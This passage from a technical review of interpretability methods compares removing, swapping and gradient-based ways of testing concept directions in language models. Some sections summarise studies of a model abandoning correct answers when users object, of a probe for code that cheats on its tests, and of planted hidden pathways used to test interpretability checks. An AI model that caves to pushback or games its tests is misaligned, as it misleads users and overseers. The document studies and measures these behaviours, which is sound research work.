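| 16 features high on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 features most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 features to which the margin is most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The second row qualifies the claim in the paper's title, *Decodability is Not Causality*. A feature's contribution to the probe's reading depends on both its alignment with the probe and its strength on the text. The researchers chose these 16 features without using the model's answers, but removing them flipped almost as many answers as removing the whole direction, so the features this probe reads from do affect the output. Ranking by alignment alone misses many of them because it ignores how strongly each feature is active. Tiwari and colleagues also draw this narrower conclusion.

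The size of the change to the activation does not explain the results. The 16 most closely aligned features accounted for 13.9% of the activation's length and the 16 shared features for only 5.7%, yet removing the shared features flipped twice as many answers.

In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared features flipped 86 answers from True to False and 4 from False to True. Tiwari and colleagues see the fact that most flips went the same way as a sign that the features are causal. However, the model had answered True on 710 of the statements, so there were many more True answers to flip. The removal flipped 12% of the True answers and 4% of the False ones, a much smaller imbalance than 86 to 4.

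Flips in one direction could also mean that the features push the model towards True regardless of the statement. The share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%, so removing the features didn't make the model honest. The gap in margin between true and false statements would be a more informative measure. If the model uses the features to distinguish true statements from false ones, removing them should shrink this gap, whereas removing a constant push towards True would leave it unchanged.

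The flip rate also depends on how many shared features the researchers remove. It rose to 31% when they removed 96 and fell to 10% when they removed 126, because removing the last 30 pushed the margin the other way.

These results come from one model, one layer, one SAE and one main probe. The model could only answer True or False, so the reported coherence of 100% means only that it always gave one of those two words. The method also requires the SAE to preserve the information the probe uses. Tiwari and colleagues tried a second probe, for code that cheats on its tests, in Qwen3-8B. The SAE's reconstruction kept only 26% of that probe's margin, and removing the probe-aligned features barely changed the probe's predictions on the real activations, so the team did not interpret that case causally.

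### A direction for giving in to pushback

A removal test needs controls, such as the random directions described in the previous section or a direction that has already failed a quality check. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) used the second kind of control in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, a study of capitulation, where a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects.

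The researchers asked eight models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, up to 568 trivia questions and then objected to the answers in four ways, such as by saying that an expert disagreed. They called a change from a correct answer to a wrong one a "flip". For each question where a model sometimes flipped and sometimes kept its answer, they subtracted the average activation before a kept answer from the average before a flip. They averaged these differences over 17 to 84 questions per model to get the capitulation direction. They had decided in advance that a direction would pass if its AUC on questions left out of the fit was at least 0.70 and also beat a threshold from shuffled labels. The directions for the three models with at least 7 billion parameters passed.

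Aamir and Bin Adil then projected the direction out at every layer in three of the models.

| Model | AUC | Check | Flip rate without removal | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | Failed | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | Passed | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | Barely passed | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

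In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the direction prevented about a quarter of the flips. The model also left slightly fewer questions without a definite answer, so it didn't become more evasive.

The data do not show that the intervention does more than disturb the models. The researchers argue that it does because the failed direction had no effect, but the interval for that direction includes −4.8, the effect in the larger Qwen model, and the two estimates differ by only about one standard error. The control also comes from a different model. Removing random or failed directions from Qwen2.5-7B itself would be a stronger test, but the study doesn't report one.

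The result for Llama is more informative, because its interval excludes an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a direction's AUC predicts whether removing it will matter, but three models from two families are too few to establish that. A fourth model, Qwen2.5-14B, passed with an AUC of 0.720. They predict that removing its direction will have no effect, but postponed that test to limit costs.

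The direction may also partly reflect the wording of the objections. Each question appeared only once with each kind of objection, so a flip and a held answer to the same question always followed different kinds of objection. In a separate analysis that kept the kind of objection fixed, the directions all had positive cosines with one another, which suggests that wording isn't the main component.

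The study describes five measurement problems that could affect similar experiments:

- Running a model at lower numerical precision changed the verdict on 10 to 12% of the conversations. The researchers used full precision throughout.
- Counting withdrawn answers as flips reversed one comparison between two kinds of objection.
- Some rewordings left out the request to reconsider, and models then disputed the objection itself, for example by saying that they have no friends. Such replies made up 50 to 99% of the apparent withdrawals.
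- The software for removing directions made Llama-3.1-8B repeat itself in 13% of conversations, against under 1% with the standard software. This happened equally often with and without the removal, so it does not bias the comparison, but the model was not behaving normally.
- In a search over individual attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens), a threshold based on the mean and standard deviation of shuffled scores was sometimes too strict. The best head in Qwen2.5-7B had an AUC of 0.840 and beat a threshold of 0.821 that allowed for the whole search, but missed its own threshold of 0.924.

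A language model also graded the answers, and it agreed with one of the researchers on 81% of a sample. An effect of 4.8 points is small compared with these sources of error, although errors that affect both conditions equally will partly cancel.

### Why removing a direction the model uses may change nothing

With few labels, the most likely reason is a poor estimate of the direction. If the estimated direction has a cosine of c with the true one, removing it leaves a fraction 1 − c² of the class gap along the true direction. In the earlier numerical example, ten examples per class gave a cosine of 0.45, so 80% of the gap would remain even though the probe's AUC is 0.999. With a hundred per class, 29% would remain. When adding a direction, a researcher can make up for a poor estimate by increasing the strength. This doesn't work for removal, which already takes out the whole component along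 the estimate. LEACE has the same weakness, since it equalises the class averages only in the sample used to fit it.

Redundancy can hide the effect of removing a direction, just as it can when adding one. If a layer stores the concept along two axes, removing one of them may change nothing. Removing the mean difference deletes both copies, because the average activation differs between labels along both axes. Redundancy within a layer is therefore mainly a problem for sparse probes and single SAE features, which may capture only one of the copies. But even removing the mean difference leaves copies at other tokens, which later layers can retrieve through attention.

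Later layers can also compensate for a removal. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer made up for part of the effect. They also found some late layers that normally reduce the score of the model's top prediction. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar but imperfect and noisy compensation for individual attention heads across many kinds of text.

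Part of this effect may come from rescaling. Transformers normalise the activation's length before each layer uses it. Suppose an activation has two components of length 1, at right angles, and each adds 1 to the margin. Without normalisation, removing one component would cut the margin from 2 to 1. If normalisation restores the activation's original length, the remaining component grows to 1.41, so the margin falls only to 1.41. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* questions whether apparent self-repair is real.

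A researcher can train new probes on the layers after the removal to check whether the concept has come back. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. When they removed it from the upper layers, accuracy fell by 17 to 46 points.

Removing the concept at every layer makes recovery harder. Aamir and Bin Adil did this with a single direction fitted at one layer, which would miss the concept wherever another layer stores it along a different direction. *LEACE* instead fits a new removal at each layer in turn, using activations that already reflect the earlier removals. Removing part of speech this way from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An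 older method that also equalises the class averages, but ignores correlations between coordinates, raised it to 3.24. Both methods remove the linear traces of part of speech, so the older method's larger effect probably comes from damage to other information. A large effect from removing a concept at every layer can therefore overstate how much the model relies on it.

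## Testing a direction by swapping its value between inputs

A swap replaces one input's value along a direction with the value from another input. Researchers also call this an interchange intervention, or activation patching along a direction. If the model then answers as it would have for the other input, the direction can carry the difference between the two inputs. Removing the direction instead deletes the value, which can leave the model with an activation that no ordinary text produces.

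### How a swap works

A swap needs two inputs with different values of the concept: a base, with activation h, and a source, with activation h′. The researcher runs the model on the base and replaces h with

h + (w·h′ − w·h)w

The value along w becomes w·h′, and everything at right angles to w stays as it was.

Swapping gives a more natural value along w than adding does, because the value comes from a real input and there is no strength to choose. In the toy model, adding 4 along u to a negative example raises its value to 3 on average, two standard deviations above a typical positive example. A swap along u can only produce values that positive examples have. However, the new value may never occur with the rest of the base's activation.

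The result also depends on how the researcher pairs the inputs. The table shows the average change in the toy model's margin for three kinds of pairs, in which the label, the formatting cue or both go from −1 in the base input to +1 in the source input.

| Direction swapped | Labels differ, formatting left to chance | Only the labels differ | Only the formatting differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 2 | 2 | 0 |
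| Mean difference | 2 | 1.22 | 0.98 |
| Discriminant | 1.04 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| v, the formatting cue | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, the mean difference looks as good as u, just as it did in the removal test. But in the last column, swapping along the mean difference moves the margin by almost 1 even though both inputs have the same concept value. A swap test should therefore include such pairs, on which the output should stay the same.

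As with removal, an error in the estimated direction weakens the test. With ten labels per class in the earlier numerical example, a swap would have only 20% of its full effect. A researcher could scale up the swap to compensate, but the resulting value might then not be one that occurs naturally.

### Training a direction on swaps

Instead of estimating a direction first and testing it afterwards, a researcher can search for the direction whose swaps work best. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this by choosing w to minimise

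−Σ log p_w(y′ | h, h′)

where the sum runs over training pairs, y′ is the correct answer for the source, and p_w is the probability that the model gives this answer after a swap along w. The model's weights stay fixed, and gradient descent changes only w.

DAS needs pairs of inputs and the correct answer for each input. A typical pair is "The author near the senators", which should be followed by "is", and "The authors near the senators", which should be followed by "are". Twenty positive and twenty negative examples can make 400 pairs, but these contain only 40 independent activations.

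With so few examples, DAS can find a direction that works only on its training pairs. Suppose the activations contain only the noise from the earlier numerical example, and no concept, and the margin equals the value along one axis. Some direction perpendicular to that axis will separate the forty examples by chance. Swapping along the direction halfway between that one and the axis moves the margin by about 0.7 on all 400 training pairs, compared with 1 for a real concept in the earlier example. On new pairs, the average effect is zero, so testing on held-out examples reveals the problem.

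Held-out examples don't help if the direction includes a real correlate of the concept. For a linear output, the direction whose swap has the largest average effect lies halfway between the mean difference and the direction the output depends on. In the toy model, this direction is 19 degrees from u, towards the formatting cue, and swapping along it moves the margin by 2.28, compared with 2 for u. The DAS objective also rewards larger shifts, though it isn't exactly the average effect. If both inputs in every training pair have the same formatting, the best direction is u.

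### CausalGym and its control tasks

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared DAS with simpler methods on 29 grammatical tasks, using Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They generated sentence pairs from templates, with 400 training and 100 test examples per task, and estimated a direction at each layer and at several positions in the sentence. They measured how far a swap moved the model's log-odds from the base's answer towards the source's. For each layer, they kept the largest effect across positions, and they averaged these effects over layers and tasks.

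DAS might succeed by finding some way to produce any requested answer. A control task tests for this by keeping the same two classes of sentence but replacing the answers with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give". The selectivity score is the effect on the real task minus the effect on this control.

| Method | Effect, 14M model | Selectivity, 14M model | Effect, 6.9B model | Selectivity, 6.9B model |
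|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 3.94 | 1.84 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 1.16 | 1.38 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Mean difference | 1.04 | 1.24 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| First principal component | 0.48 | 0.54 | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Discriminant | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS had by far the largest effect at every model size, but in the 6.9-billion-parameter model it had lower selectivity than both the probe and the mean difference. Selectivity can exceed the effect because a swap can move the control answers the wrong way. Arora and colleagues also found that DAS had an effect in a freshly initialised model, which had not learned any grammar.

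The control is a stricter test for DAS than for the other methods. DAS learns a new direction for "dog" and "give", while the probe and mean-difference directions stay the same because the classes haven't changed. Low selectivity therefore shows that a large DAS effect is weak evidence of a mechanism, but it doesn't show that DAS found the wrong direction for the real task.

The probe also beat the mean difference here, although it did worse than the mean difference in the steering experiments described earlier. This may be partly because, for most model sizes, Arora and colleagues reported the better of two probes with different settings.

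Their results also show that the choice of token matters. In sentences such as "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", predicting "any" as the next word depends on the earlier "No". In Pythia-1B, swaps worked at "that" in early layers, at "has" in the middle layers and at "landed" in later ones. A researcher who tested only one token could miss the effect at most layers. DAS and probes largely identified the same positions, though their effects differed in size.

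The more recent Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) compares methods on shared tasks. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that RelP was the best attribution method on this benchmark. RelP uses a simplified backward pass to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It was tested on ranking a model's existing components, so the result doesn't show which method finds the best direction.

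### A swap that creates its own effect

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that swapping a direction's value can change the output through a route that the model doesn't use on ordinary text. They built such a direction by combining two others. One varies with the concept but doesn't affect the output, and the other affects the output but never varies.

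To show this, the toy model needs one more axis, t, which is zero on every example and is added to the margin, making it u + t. Swapping along v has no effect because the output doesn't depend on v, and neither does swapping along t, because t is the same for every input. But swapping along w = (v + t)/√2 does change the output. The average gap between the classes is 1.6 along v, so it is 1.6/√2 = 1.13 along w. Adding 1.13w to a negative example raises both v and t by 0.8. The margin therefore rises by 0.8, which is 40% of the effect of swapping u. A shift of this size raises the share of negative examples that the model classifies as positive from 16% to 42%.

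The output's response to this mixture depends on t moving away from zero, which never happens on ordinary text. The mixture still seems to meet both conditions for a causal direction, because its value changes with the concept and the output responds when that value changes within its normal range. Removing the mixture gives the same false impression, because it cuts the margin gap between the classes from 2 to 1.2.

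Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence says that Mary and John visited a shop and then stops at "John handed some milk to", the model completes it with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that some attention heads pass on whether this name came first or second, and that the MLP in layer 8, the part of the layer that processes each token separately, contributes little. This MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron space have no effect on later layers.

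One experiment used DAS to train a direction in the MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream after the same layer. It then swapped the value along each direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders. Each cell in the table gives the reduction in the margin between the correct and incorrect names, followed by the share of answers that flipped. A reduction above 100% means the model scored the incorrect name higher on average.

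| What the researchers swapped | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% / 0.0% | 124% / 54.8% |
| The trained direction | 47% / 4.2% | 141% / 74.8% |
| Only its readable part | 14% / 0.2% | 128% / 63.1% |
| Only its unreadable part | 0% / 0.0% | 14% / 0.4% |

In the MLP, swapping the trained direction had a much larger effect than swapping the whole activation that contained it. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers swapped only the part of the direction that later layers can read. As in the toy model, the unreadable part distinguished the two name orders much better than the readable part. The researchers also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the effect doesn't require anything the MLP has learned.

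The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks, so DAS can also find directions that the model uses. The split between readable and unreadable dimensions is less exact there, because every dimension affects some later component. The researchers counted a dimension as readable if it affected the attention patterns of three heads known to be important for this task.

Makelov and colleagues expect such mixtures to exist in most MLPs between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it. The MLP's input contains the feature, so some combination of its neurons that later components can't read will probably vary with it. Some other combination can write to the direction that the later component reads. They recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers compute at a token must pass through it to reach later layers.

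### The reply to the illusion argument

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept the mathematics but reject the word "illusion". They consider it normal for activations to vary along directions that the next step ignores, so a faithful direction may also have a part that the next step ignores.

They support this with a small network from the original paper. The network copies a number x into the first and third of three hidden units and leaves the second at zero. Its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit carries the signal, so swapping its value from x = 1 to x = 5 changes the output from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues calculate that swapping only the readable part of the third unit's direction gives 1.8, which is 20% of the change. The test would therefore reject a direction that Makelov and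 colleagues consider faithful.

This calculation uses the readable part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, and the swap then gives the full change to 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but the arithmetic shows that it makes the loss smaller. The rescaled test still doesn't work in this network. Because there is only one output, every direction that affects it has the same readable part after rescaling, so the illusory direction passes too.

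The test becomes informative when later layers read several dimensions separately. If later layers in the toy model read u and t separately before adding them, the readable part of (v + t)/√2 is t, and swapping t has no effect. The test's result therefore depends on where in the model the researcher separates storing a value from reading it. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in their small network, where rotating the hidden units turns the illusory direction into the faithful one. They argue that the boundaries between components in a real model are not arbitrary in this way, because attention heads and MLPs have different functions.

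Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. They regard the search as a failure because the direction it found flips only 4.2% of answers, while their own studies often reach around 85%. They point out that the margin can halve with hardly any change in behaviour, for example if the probability of the correct name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%. In the GPT-2 result, though, the average margin corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1, and the 47% reduction lowers them to about 6 to 1. An effect of that size needs an explanation, because the component normally contributes almost nothing.

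Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the illusory directions that Makelov and colleagues also reported for factual recall, such as one that makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each of these directions on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues note that such a direction may simply force one answer and would probably not work on other facts.

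When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, DAS flipped 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, close to the original results. Neither team believes the model stores the order of the names in the MLP. The reply also doesn't refute the construction, so a swap can still work even if the model never uses the direction on ordinary text. It does weaken the evidence that this happens often, and it shows that splitting a direction into parts can't always determine whether the model uses it.

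### Planting a wrong pathway on purpose

Measuring how often swaps mislead requires knowing which ones succeed for the wrong reason. To make this possible, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four models (Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B). Each pathway had 24 units that stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models' ordinary answers didn't change. A unit became active only if an intervention pushed a later layer's input beyond the range seen on those prompts. The researchers counted an intervention as a success through the wrong mechanism if it produced the source's answer with the pathway on but not with it off.

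The two tasks were choosing a verb that agrees with its subject and choosing "he" or "she". In three of the four pathway designs, at least some individual neurons took values they never take in ordinary runs. In the fourth, the pathway acted through 128 existing neurons and kept each one within its natural range, so only the combination of values was unusual.

#### What DAS found

For DAS trained on models with one of the first three designs, the table gives the share of successful swaps in which the planted pathway supplied more than half of the margin.

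| Model | Pronouns | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

On the pronoun task, DAS nearly always used the planted pathway, although the model had its own way to choose a pronoun. Liu and Chen suggest that the models' own signal is stronger for verb agreement, which would make DAS less likely to use the planted pathway there.

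Liu and Chen made the pathways powerful and designed half of the units to push towards an answer, so these percentages don't estimate how often DAS goes wrong in ordinary models. The results show that DAS will take a shortcut if one is available and easy to use.

In GPT-2, penalizing unusual activity in later layers cut the share of pronoun successes that relied on the pathway from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the overall success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty helped much less when the researchers barred DAS from the directions that carried most of the real signal. With the first three designs, 17–41% of these restricted swaps on pronouns still succeeded, and 92–100% of those successes relied mainly on the pathway.

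#### Detecting the wrong mechanism

Liu and Chen compared three ways to detect a misleading swap. The most obvious is to check whether the altered activation looks unusual. The other two rerun the model after the swap, restrict neurons in later layers to their normal behaviour, and measure how much of the margin disappears. One keeps each neuron within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer. The other begins by moving each layer's activity towards that of similar ordinary runs, so it can also detect unusual combinations of neuron values.

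The table gives the AUC for distinguishing wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. The ranges cover both tasks and all four models.

| Measure | Individual neurons outside their range | Only the combination unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the altered activation to its nearest natural neighbour | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Margin lost when each later neuron stays in its range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
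| Margin lost when later layers also stay close to ordinary runs | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The distance measure was usually worse than guessing at separating misleading swaps from genuine ones, because the misleading swaps tended to stay closer to natural activations. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can be enough to trigger a planted pathway, while genuine successes often need a larger one. A swap that stays close to natural activations is therefore not necessarily safer to interpret.

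The range check scores highly partly because the first three designs create exactly the abnormality it detects. The fourth design is more realistic, and neither check was reliable on it. For pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B, both scored below 0.5. The results can also be fragile. When the researchers repeated one GPT-2 run on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and the range check's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

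#### Models without planted pathways

Liu and Chen then applied the range check to the original models. They flagged a success if the restriction removed more than a typical natural margin. For ordinary swaps, mean-difference additions and standard DAS, they flagged at most 0.8% of successes for any model and task.

They also tried a restricted form of DAS that could not use the direction found by standard DAS or the main directions in which activations vary. In Pythia-6.9B, with only one of these main directions excluded, it succeeded on 24 to 33% of examples. The check flagged none of the 2,232 successes, probably because the real signal extends beyond the excluded directions.

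In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, the check flagged 49 of 154 successes on verb agreement and 10 of 71 on pronouns with one main direction excluded. Excluding four main directions gave almost the same numbers. All the flagged cases came from swaps at the final token in layer 20. They involved neurons that are normally active but had moved outside their usual range. At the same token and layer, standard DAS had only 2 flagged cases in 808 successes.

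Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody knows the correct mechanism in an unmodified model. Later layers may also compensate when the check restricts them, which could make the dependence look larger than it is. The low rates elsewhere are only partly reassuring because the check can miss wrong-mechanism successes. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94% of these successes for the first three designs but at most 2.6% for the fourth. The check also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it would miss a pathway through attention.

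### Checks for a successful swap

The controls for adding a direction also apply to swaps, and a few further checks can expose a misleading direction. The table gives their results on the toy model with the extra axis t, measured as the average change in the margin.

| Check | Swap along u | Swap along (v + t)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels differ, formatting left to chance | 2 | 0.8 |
| Only the labels differ | 2 | 0 |
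| Only the formatting differs | 0 | 1 |
| Swap only the part that varies | 2 | 0 |
| Swap only the part that later layers read | 2 | 0 |
| Hold t at its natural value of zero | 2 | 0 |

The second and third checks take the least effort, but they work only if the researcher suspects the right cue. Swapping the two parts separately requires no guess about the cue, but the researcher must know what later layers read. The output weights define this for an MLP's neurons, but it is only approximate for the residual stream. The last check is a toy version of Liu and Chen's range check and also misses unusual combinations.

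Swapping the whole activation is another useful comparison. In GPT-2's MLP, this swap had almost no effect, which was the clearest sign that the trained direction was misleading. But the comparison can fail to reveal a misleading direction if the activation also contains a genuine one. In the toy model, swapping the whole activation moves the margin by 2 because the activation includes u, so an effect of 0.8 from the mixture would not look suspicious.

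For DAS, the researcher should also repeat the training with arbitrary answers, as Arora and colleagues did, and test on pairs with new words and sentence templates. Makelov and colleagues found that DAS could overfit when its training sentences contained only a few names. More flexible methods are even harder to interpret, because sufficiently flexible maps can match any network to any algorithm, according to a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that Liu and Chen cite.

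With few labels, the mean difference is a safer starting point. It gives t no weight because t is zero on every example. A penalised logistic regression also gives t no weight, because its weight vector is a weighted sum of the training activations. Both methods can still pick up the formatting cue, but their swap effects can't come from an axis that never varies in the training examples. A moderate swap effect from one of these directions is therefore better evidence that the model uses the concept than a larger effect from DAS trained on the same forty examples.

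## Using gradients and interventions to find the direction

Labelled examples are scarce because people have to write or check them. Gradients and interventions need only the model, some text and computing time, so a researcher can collect thousands of them. They also show which directions affect the output, whereas labels show which directions track the concept. A researcher with forty labels can therefore use gradients and interventions to rule out most of the 4,096 dimensions, then use the labels to choose among the rest.

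### What a gradient shows

The gradient g of the output margin m at an activation h lists how fast the margin changes with each coordinate. For a small step of size a along a unit direction w,

m(h + aw) ≈ m(h) + a(g·w)

All 4,096 entries of g can be computed with one run of the model and one backward pass, the calculation that computes gradients during training. In the original toy model, the margin equals the value along u, so the gradient is u at every input and gives the right direction without any labels.

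Finding the direction is harder in real models, partly because the output can depend on directions along which activations never vary on ordinary text. The previous section added such an axis, t, which is zero on every example, and changed the margin to u + t. The gradient then points halfway between the u and t axes.

| Direction | Needs labels | Cosine with u | Change in the margin per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
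| Discriminant | Yes | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Mean difference | Yes | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Gradient | No | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Gradient, restricted to axes that vary | No | 1 | 1 |

The unrestricted gradient moves the margin most, but half of its effect comes through t. Unlabelled activations are enough to exclude t, because t never varies in them.

The gradient also picks up influences unrelated to the concept. Suppose the margin includes another term, b, a general tendency to answer "positive" that varies from text to text regardless of the label. The gradient gives b as much weight as u. Excluding b requires labels, because unlabelled text can't show that b has the same average in both classes. The researcher therefore needs the gradient to exclude v, unlabelled text to exclude t, and labels to exclude b.

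### Three factors behind a direction's effect

In a real model, the gradient changes from one input to the next. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) analyses what determines a direction's effect on a particular input. It measures a concept by the total probability of next words that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. Let p be the vector of probabilities for each possible next word, and let r be a vector with a 1 for each word that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other word. This total is then r·p.

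The derivation has three steps:

1. Adding aw to the activation changes the model's score for each word by about Δz = aJw, where the matrix J contains the derivative of every score with respect to every coordinate.
2. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. To first order, the probability of word i changes by pᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δz̄), where Δz̄ is the average change in score, weighted by p. A word becomes more likely only if its score rises by more than this average.
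3. Summing over the concept's words gives Σᵢ pᵢrᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δz̄), which is the covariance between r and Δz under the probabilities p.

A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

change in r·p ≈ a × σ(Jw) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jw)

The first factor, σ(Jw), is capacity, which measures how much a step along w changes the output in any way. The second, σ(r), is responsiveness, which equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the concept's current probability. It is small when the concept is very unlikely or almost certain. The third is alignment, which is positive if the step favours the concept's words over the others.

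Suppose four words are equally likely and only one expresses the concept. Direction A raises that word's score by 1 per unit, and direction B does the same for another word. Both directions have a capacity of 0.43, and the responsiveness is also 0.43. The alignment is 1 for A and −0.33 for B, so A raises the concept's probability at a rate of 0.19 per unit and B lowers it at a rate of 0.06 per unit. If the concept's word had a probability of 1%, A's rate would fall to 0.01.

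Capacity is closely related to K, the side effect that Sadeghi and Becker held constant in their steering experiments. For a small step of size a, the divergence between the old and new output distributions is about a²/2 times the squared capacity. Capacity therefore cancels out when a researcher compares directions at equal divergence on the same prompts, and only alignment distinguishes them. High capacity is an advantage mainly when the length of the added vector is limited. It also makes each unit of added length more disruptive where the researcher doesn't want the output to change.

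### How the factors vary in real models

Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. GPT-4.1-mini completed the same sentence openings with and without each concept. A word counted as expressing the concept if it appeared only in the completions with the concept. This definition is rough because many ordinary words will be missing by chance from a few hundred sentences without the concept.

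Across 64 random directions and a wide range of strengths, capacity closely predicted how much the output changed. Capacity was also concentrated in a few directions. The researchers measured this concentration with the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the squared capacity along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The ratio equals k if k directions have the same nonzero λ and the rest have zero.

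| Model | Median effective number of sensitive directions |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 |

These numbers are about 1% of each model's dimensions. They range from 8–13 in early layers to 37–97 in late ones. The other directions can still have an effect when the ratio is low. For example, ten directions with λ = 1 and 4,000 with λ = 0.0015 would give a ratio of about 26, but the weak directions would make up over a third of the total λ.

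The mean difference had 90% more capacity than a random direction, while a linear probe had only 38% more. This may help explain why the mean difference steered better than probes in earlier experiments.

The direction that best promotes a concept also depended heavily on the text. Shafran and Geva calculated it separately at different positions in eight neutral texts per concept. In early layers, the directions for the same concept were nearly at right angles to each other. In later layers, their average cosine stayed below 0.2 in most of the models. When a direction from one context was applied in another, it kept less than 10% of the best local direction's alignment in early layers and at most 40% in later ones.

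These figures may exaggerate the differences. The formula for the best direction multiplies by the inverse of the capacity matrix, much as the discriminant multiplies by the inverse covariance. It can therefore give large weights to directions that barely affect the output in one context but matter in another. A less extreme direction might transfer better.

To test responsiveness, the researchers looked at which words gained probability when they added a direction. While the text stayed fairly fluent, about 94.5% of the gain went to words that were already among the most likely 2.5%. This was also true of random directions. But Llama has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the top 2.5% contains about 3,200, which covers most plausible continuations. Steering can therefore still make an unlikely word much more common.

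The main experiment added mean differences to activations from 16,000 passages of web text and compared cases in the top and bottom quarter for each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect on the concept's probability by 84%, low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, and low alignment could reverse it. These results follow from the formula for very small steps, so the experiment mainly shows that the approximation remains useful for larger steps.

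The formula can also help choose which tokens to steer. When Shafran and Geva added a direction only at the quarter of tokens with the largest predicted effect, the steering score was 44% higher on average than with a random quarter. It was higher in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer.

### Probes restricted to sensitive directions

Shafran and Geva used capacity to train what they call causal probes. They averaged the capacity matrix over the training texts, kept the 128 directions with the most capacity, and trained a linear probe on only those directions. They needed more directions than the 23 to 47 above because the sensitive subspace differs between contexts.

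They then steered each model on 16 neutral sentence openings, using some to choose the steering strength and others to score it. The score combined fluency with how clearly the text expressed the concept.

| Model | Median improvement in steering over an ordinary probe |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 118% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% |

Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. The restriction thus removed components that helped classify text but did little for steering. However, the causal probes often performed only about as well as the mean difference, which needs no gradients. The results are better evidence of what is wrong with ordinary probes than of a need to replace the mean difference.

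In the original toy model, u is the only direction with any capacity. Restricting the discriminant (2, 4) to u gives (2, 0). This lowers accuracy from 92% to 84% but raises the change in the margin per unit from 0.45 to 1. Adding 2.2 units of the discriminant would produce the same change as adding one unit along u. The extra movement along v is harmless here, but it might not be in a real model.

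Restricting a probe to the directions that most affect the margin doesn't guarantee that it finds a causal direction. If the margin is u + t and t is naturally zero, the most sensitive direction lies halfway between the u and t axes. A probe restricted to that direction classifies exactly as well as u and steers better, changing the margin by 1.41 per unit compared with 1 for u. A swap along it changes the margin by 2, the same as a swap along u. Holding t at zero halves the swap's effect, which shows that the other half came through t. A safer procedure would first use unlabelled text to exclude directions that hardly vary.

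#### How many labels the restriction could save

Finding the direction in a smaller space should also require fewer labels, according to the earlier sampling formula. The table applies the formula to the example with 2,000 dimensions, assuming the subspace contains the true direction.

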